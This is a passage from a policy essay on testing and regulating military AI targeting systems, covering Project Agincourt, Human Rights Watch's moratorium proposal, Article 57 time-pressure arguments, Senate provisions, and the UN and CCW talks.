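Kuntz illustrates why speed might matter so much by imagining an invading force that has to cover about 100 miles, roughly the distance from mainland China to Taiwan. Defenders would have to identify a large number of moving targets, assign weapons to them and fire before the invaders arrived, and people might not be able to do this quickly enough. She wants better ways to predict errors because she thinks the United States may need a network that can. Her scenario justifies preparing fast systems and testing them well in peacetime, but not rushing a review when a government can choose when to attack.

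The Pentagon plans to test autonomous weapons partly through their use in combat. Hegseth set up Project Agincourt in September 2026 to speed up their adoption. The programme's leaders wrote in a letter, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the military expands and which it cuts.

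No laboratory can fully reproduce combat, so it makes sense to use evidence from real operations. But a unit can count destroyed vehicles within hours, while investigators may need months to establish how many civilians died. A system that scores well on destroyed vehicles could therefore spread through the armed forces before anyone has counted its mistakes.

### The argument for a moratorium

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), published for UN talks in June, objects to this use of the battlefield. It calls for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system until states have put safeguards in place, including reliable data, predictable systems and a pace of work that people can follow.

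The organisation argues that an army cannot lawfully use a system whose behaviour it does not understand, even if a particular attack happens to harm no civilians. The law of war prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires, and nobody can limit effects they cannot anticipate. Human Rights Watch doubts that current tests provide enough understanding. Engineers struggle to apply formal proofs to AI, simulations show only part of a system's behaviour, and data from one war may be a poor guide to the next.

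This reasoning applies most clearly to a weapon that fires by itself. If an analyst verifies a recommended target with other evidence, the army can anticipate the effects of the strike without knowing how the software works. The reasoning is much stronger when the analyst has 20 seconds and no other evidence, because the attack then depends almost entirely on the software's output.

Article 57 leaves open whether an army can cite lack of time as a reason for poor checks if it created the time pressure by choosing a faster method. Human Rights Watch argues that it cannot. This seems right, since otherwise an army could weaken its own duties by buying faster software. An army under attack is in a different position, because the enemy has set the pace.

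Human Rights Watch and Kwik partly agree about repeated assessment. Human Rights Watch welcomes gradual improvement but rejects it as a substitute for testing before use, and Kwik assumes that this testing will happen. They differ on the uncertainty that remains after testing, because Kwik would accept some of it and Human Rights Watch wants "sufficient confidence" before an army uses a system. Neither specifies an acceptable error rate. States would have to agree on one, such as one error in 1,000 approved targets, before testers could tell them how many trials they need.

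Of the operational cases, a moratorium might have had the most effect in Gaza, where Lavender generated far more names than staff could have found by hand. It might have changed little in Minab, because the site was probably already on a target list and planners could have attacked it without AI. It is not clear that a moratorium would have covered Patriot's older, rule-based software.

A moratorium would also be hard to enforce, because a foreign government would know even less than Central Command does about which American strikes involved AI. A state that obeyed the moratorium could end up fighting one that did not. The obeying state might also lose software that would have caught a tired analyst's mistakes, although states could write an exception for tools used only to find reasons to cancel an attack.

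### What governments have done

Members of the US Congress responded to Minab with proposals to force the release of the Pentagon's inquiry. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports on broader Senate measures on military AI. One provision of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the provision is only in the Senate's version and may not become law.

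The people who will use a system often know best what realistic conditions look like, so a command with its own testers could run better exercises. But it would also have a strong interest in favorable results. If tests revealed faults like Patriot's, a command whose budget depended on the system might not push hard to fix them.

Under a Pentagon policy described in Arms Control Today, AI companies must accept "any lawful use" of their models. This reduces the companies' influence and leaves decisions about war to the government, where most people would want them. But a company that has tested its model only for summarising documents may no longer be able to forbid its use for choosing targets, and the military would then have to do the missing tests itself.

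The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/58 on military AI, adopted in December 2025, led to informal talks in Geneva the following June. Human Rights Watch urged states there to develop common good practices for testing, legal reviews, audits and investigations after attacks. It also criticized earlier international declarations on "responsible" military AI as too abstract, and said their language may obscure states' existing duties.

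A review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons, is scheduled for November 2026. States have discussed autonomous weapons in an expert group under that treaty. An agreement limited to those weapons would not cover Lavender or the Maven Smart System as long as a person formally approves each target.
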